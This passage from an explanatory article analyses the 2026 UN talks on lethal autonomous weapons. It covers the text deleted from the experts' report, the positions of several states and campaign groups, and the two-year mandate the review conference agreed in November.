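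In den Bosch deleted the limit on engagements because delegations disagreed about whether they needed it alongside the limit on scale. Türkiye, a major exporter of drones, supported the deletion, arguing that a commander cannot usefully fix the number of engagements in advance when several platforms attack together. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots replied that a system able to carry out unlimited engagements seems neither lawful nor acceptable. Türkiye's objection is weak for drones that destroy themselves when they strike, since 12 of them can make at most 12 attacks. It is stronger for guns and reusable drones, but those weapons could also repeat a mistake the most times.

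A weapon could comply with the deactivation measure either by letting its users stop it or by destroying itself when a timer ran out. A timer satisfies the wording, but it wouldn't help an operator who notices a school bus beside the target halfway through the mission. The draft also didn't define "timely".

The learning swarm breaks the rule on mission parameters because it adds a new type of truck to its targets without human approval. Other changes are harder to classify. If the swarm found few targets and lowered the confidence score required for an attack, its list of targets would stay the same, but the drones would attack more harmless vehicles.

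Türkiye wanted the rule to apply only while a weapon was active in an operation. It also suggested that people could authorise the later use of a modified system rather than each modification. It reasoned that a weapon that has lost contact because of jamming may need to change its behaviour to defend itself, navigate or finish its mission. In den Bosch thought that unapproved changes were undesirable whether or not the weapon was in action. The risk in Türkiye's approach is that a weapon that has changed its own parameters differs somewhat from the one that testers and lawyers approved.

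#### The deletions in the last days

Some parts of the draft were removed shortly before the end. In den Bosch cut a paragraph against making or transferring weapons that can't comply with the law of war. According to a United Nations transcript of 3 September, he did so because some delegations rejected "shall" for sounding like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken obligations that states already have.

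Diplomats cut more of the text on the final night. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The Washington Post, as relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, reported that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day. They also removed a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had identified.

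The removal of "reliable" matters most for capability requirements, because it was the word closest to something a tester could measure. The adopted report requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances, but they can understand a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle three times in ten. The report still restricts systems that can't comply with the law of war, so an extremely unreliable weapon would remain unlawful. Without a shared standard of reliability, governments would have to argue about how unreliable a weapon must be to break that law.

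There was a legitimate reason for caution, since In den Bosch acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations didn't regard these technical terms as agreed concepts in the law of war or as having one shared meaning. He tried to solve this by explaining the terms in the text, which seems better than deleting them.

### What governments and campaigners want

The ICRC called the July draft of the report a strong enough basis for negotiations but proposed two additions. One would ban developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. This wording echoes the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

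Neither rule depends on how intelligent the weapon is. Harpy would remain legal against military radars. The swarm would break the second rule once it began attacking a model of truck that civilians also drive. Borderline cases would still be disputed, such as a drone whose target profile is a motorcycle, because there is rarely much reason to attack a motorcycle without its rider.

Better machines could weaken some of the Red Cross's reasons for the ban on targeting people and strengthen others. Its concern about wounded and surrendering soldiers would weaken if a machine could reliably recognise them. It also fears that armed groups would acquire such weapons and that police forces would adopt them, although human rights law permits force only as a last resort. These two concerns might grow as the weapons improved, because a secret police force would find a drone more attractive if it could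 reliably find one person in a crowd.

Campaigners want a similar treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) describes a widely supported proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and to require such control over all others. Stop Killer Robots told the September meeting that the same level of control, "sufficient", should always be required, though the measures needed to achieve it could vary. Its members would worry less about unpredictable weapons if testers could show that the weapons were predictable, but the moral objections to letting any machine decide to kill would remain.

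The United States accepts that people must make judgements in good faith when they use these weapons, but it regards control and human judgement as ways of complying with the law rather than as separate legal standards. American diplomats argued that weapons have contained automated controls for decades, and that these controls carry out judgements people made earlier. They also opposed making indirect control depend on a specific human finding that an attack is lawful, saying that existing law doesn't require such a finding and that it isn't always possible to make one. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that both Washington and Moscow prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

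The American point about automated controls is right for weapons like Phalanx and Harpy. It is less reassuring for the learning swarm, whose controls may no longer match what its users decided. The legal claim that there is no separate duty of human control doesn't depend on technology.

Russia holds that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons and sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that human control is important but that each state should choose the form it takes. He also said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm that attacks cause. More capable weapons would strengthen this last argument, but they would also make Russia's opposition to the word "reliable" harder to explain, since weapons as good as Russia expects would easily meet a reliability requirement.

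China supports the continued development of rules within the CCW, provided that states agree on them by consensus. Its concern about older weapons triggered by their targets is about which weapons the rules should cover, so it would remain however capable new weapons became.

Türkiye has the most detailed legal objections. It isn't a party to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and it doesn't want the report to create duties for it indirectly. Before the report was adopted, Türkiye stated for the record that "must" refers only to obligations each state already has. It also said that the rule on mission parameters doesn't prevent a weapon from navigating or protecting itself within human-approved limits. Türkiye opposes using the group's work as a basis for a binding treaty, and it wants no obligation to share source code or training data. Better machines would strengthen its case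 for weapons that adapt under jamming, but secrecy about code and data would make it harder to convince other states that the machines were better.

### The two-year mandate

The experts' report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of starting to negotiate binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, or about 55 percent of its members. That is a majority, but the CCW decides by consensus.

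The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise. Over the next two years a group of experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said the work would clarify which weapons countries can prohibit and which they can regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

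Accounts differ on how strongly the United States resisted a binding agreement. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, names it alongside Russia as an opponent. The Guardian's report, relayed in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, describes Russia as the main obstacle and says that American diplomats sought consensus but hesitated over a binding treaty. The same report lists Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, and China among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

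Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate. It pointed to an October resolution in a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations, according to Anews.

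Those states could write a treaty outside the CCW, where no single government could block it. They could include the ban on targeting people and restore the reliability requirement. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions took this route in 2008, and Russia, Ukraine and the United States all stayed out. Russia and Ukraine have since used cluster munitions against each other, and the United States supplied some of Ukraine's.
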